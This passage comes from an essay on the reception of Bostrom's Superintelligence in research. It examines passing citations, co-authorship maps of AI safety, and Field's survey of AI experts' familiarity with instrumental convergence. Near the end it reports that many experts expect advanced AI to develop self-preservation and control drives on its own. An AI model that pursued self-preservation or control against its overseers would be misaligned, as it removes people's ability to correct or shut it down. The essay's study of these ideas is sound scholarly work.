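All three papers turn the thesis into something to measure, but only one cites *Superintelligence*. That paper also cites Bostrom's article in support of the same sentence, so deleting the reference to the book would change nothing. The test for passing citations can therefore understate a book's importance when an author gives several references for one idea. The three papers were chosen because they use the term, so they can't show how often researchers omit the book.

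For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and asked whether they knew the term "instrumental convergence". Field credits Omohundro for the term and cites none of the four books. But Field took the survey's safety terms from two literature reviews, and one of them, by Everitt and colleagues, cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so the paper cites the book indirectly. A paper that cites the same review for something unrelated to Bostrom would have the same indirect link, so a count of indirect citations would need checking by hand.

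### How many citations are made in passing

The best evidence on citation without use comes from asking researchers about their own citations. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed researchers who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two of the references in their paper. The 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references on how much each had influenced their research choices, from 1 (very minor) to 5 (very major). A 2 meant that the reference had affected only a small part of the paper, such as a sentence or two in the discussion. They gave 54 per cent of the references a 1 or a 2.

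Teplitskiy and colleagues found that highly cited works were more likely than little-cited ones to have had a major influence on the papers citing them, although one might expect famous works to be cited more often just for their authority. The estimated chance that a reference had major influence (a rating of 4 or 5) was 6.2 per cent for a work with one citation, 15.6 per cent for one with 1,000, and 20.6 per cent for one with 10,000. They compared references rated by the same author, so the result does not depend on some authors giving higher ratings than others.

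Harris and Anthis give a total of 2,513 citations for what is almost certainly *Superintelligence*. For a work with that many citations, the figures above imply a chance of about 17 per cent that the work had a major influence on a given citing paper. That would be roughly 440 citations from papers in which the book had a major influence and more than 2,000 from papers in which it did not. The estimate is rough because it treats a popular book like an ordinary reference, but it suggests that even a work that has strongly influenced hundreds of papers gets most of its citations from papers it influenced less.

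Ratings varied only slightly between fields, which gives a little support for comparing philosophy with machine learning. But two fields with the same overall share of passing citations can still use a particular book very differently, as philosophers and technical researchers seem to do with *Superintelligence*.

The survey also gives a reason to doubt the judgements in the previous two sections. Its highest rating, 5, is for a reference that "motivated the entire project". A citation of *Superintelligence* could therefore deserve a 5 even if it looks passing because the method doesn't depend on the book. Only the researchers can say whether the book led them to their subject, and they may not remember accurately years later.

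Software can sort citations on a much larger scale, though less finely. Meng and colleagues built a program that separates papers that both cite a source and use its catchphrase from papers that do only one. Citations without the catchphrase were extremely rare for papers that introduced a concept, and more common for papers that introduced a dataset or a tool. Meng and colleagues also found little clearly positive or negative language around either kind of citation, perhaps because an idea has to be widely accepted before people stop citing its source. *Superintelligence* is different because both defenders and critics of its argument cite it.

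A similar search could find papers that cite *Superintelligence* but never mention superintelligence, orthogonality, instrumental convergence or control. Most of these would probably be passing citations. The search would miss a medical imaging paper that mentions superintelligence only once, in its first sentence, so someone would still have to read a sample.

### Why two studies used co-authorship instead

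Because of problems like these, some researchers who map AI safety avoid citations. Roytburg and Miller, who found that safety and ethics specialists mostly write within their own group, studied co-authors instead because citation data are noisy, a citation is an imperfect sign of how someone received a work, and citations run in only one direction. Co-authors have worked together and presumably know each other's research.

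A second group, who mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers, gave similar reasons. They said that a citation can be praise or criticism, while co-authorship is public and fairly unambiguous. They also saw no convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a field that moves quickly and publishes much of its work as blog posts and preprints. Finally, they wanted to study collaboration rather than influence.

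These are good reasons for that purpose, but co-authorship can't show who reads the four books. Each book has a single author, so it would not appear in a co-authorship network. A philosopher in Finland and an engineer in California can both build on *Superintelligence* without writing a paper with Bostrom or with each other. Roytburg and Miller accept that co-authorship misses this kind of influence and that citation networks capture some of it.

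Citations are also useful for studying a book's reception because they show which work referred to which, whereas co-authorship links do not show who influenced whom. Citations have dates too, so they can show when a book first reached a field. Combining citation and co-authorship data could show whether people who cite *Superintelligence* mostly write papers together. If they do, fifty citing papers might represent a single research community.

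### How many AI experts know the ideas

A survey can measure familiarity without relying on references. For one such survey, Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10 per cent. Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 professional contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

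Respondents rated their knowledge of four safety concepts on a five-point scale. These included scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, and coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The table leaves out respondents who said they knew "a little".

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew a fair amount, or knew it well |
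|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which understates familiarity. The 21 per cent knew at least a fair amount about it, and some of the other 79 per cent had heard of it or knew a little. Many were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms. For example, 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn from data. Some of the ignorance about safety terms may therefore just reflect how specialised researchers are.

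People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, a weak relationship that accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Among those familiar with the concept, 29 per cent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But only about 23 of the 111 people (21 per cent) were familiar with it, so the gap amounts to about seven of them agreeing instead of nine or ten.

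Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers both know the terms and are worried, so they could produce much of the correlation between familiarity and worry by themselves, although there were very few of them. Field gives their share as 9.3 per cent, which would be eight people if the total was 86, a figure that fits the percentages for all the occupations.

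The survey also included a small persuasion experiment. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an excerpt by Russell on the alignment problem and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but no text clearly changed their opinions. This is some evidence against the idea that people are sceptical only because they haven't seen the arguments. But a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor substitute for *Human Compatible*, and Field did not ask whether respondents had read any of the books.

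In Field's survey, 63 per cent of the 111 respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. If they were a random sample of AI experts, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, which would still leave a majority unfamiliar with the term. Self-selection is a bigger problem, and the margin of error doesn't account for it. People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer, and Field deliberately included some safety researchers, so the share of machine learning researchers who didn't know the term may have been higher than 63 per cent. Among the academics in the sample it was 70 per cent, though the survey can't support precise comparisons between occupations. Familiarity may also have risen since Field published the survey in February 2025, as safety papers have become much more common.

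These results make obliteration an unlikely explanation for low citation counts in machine learning as a whole, because an idea has to become common knowledge before people stop citing its source. Most machine learning researchers who don't cite Bostrom on instrumental convergence probably don't know the term. Obliteration is more plausible among safety researchers, who know the term much better.

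People can accept the idea without knowing the term. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent of them accepted something close to Bostrom's conclusion while knowing little or nothing about instrumental convergence. They could have got the idea from a colleague, a film or their own reasoning, and would have had no reason to cite *Superintelligence*.
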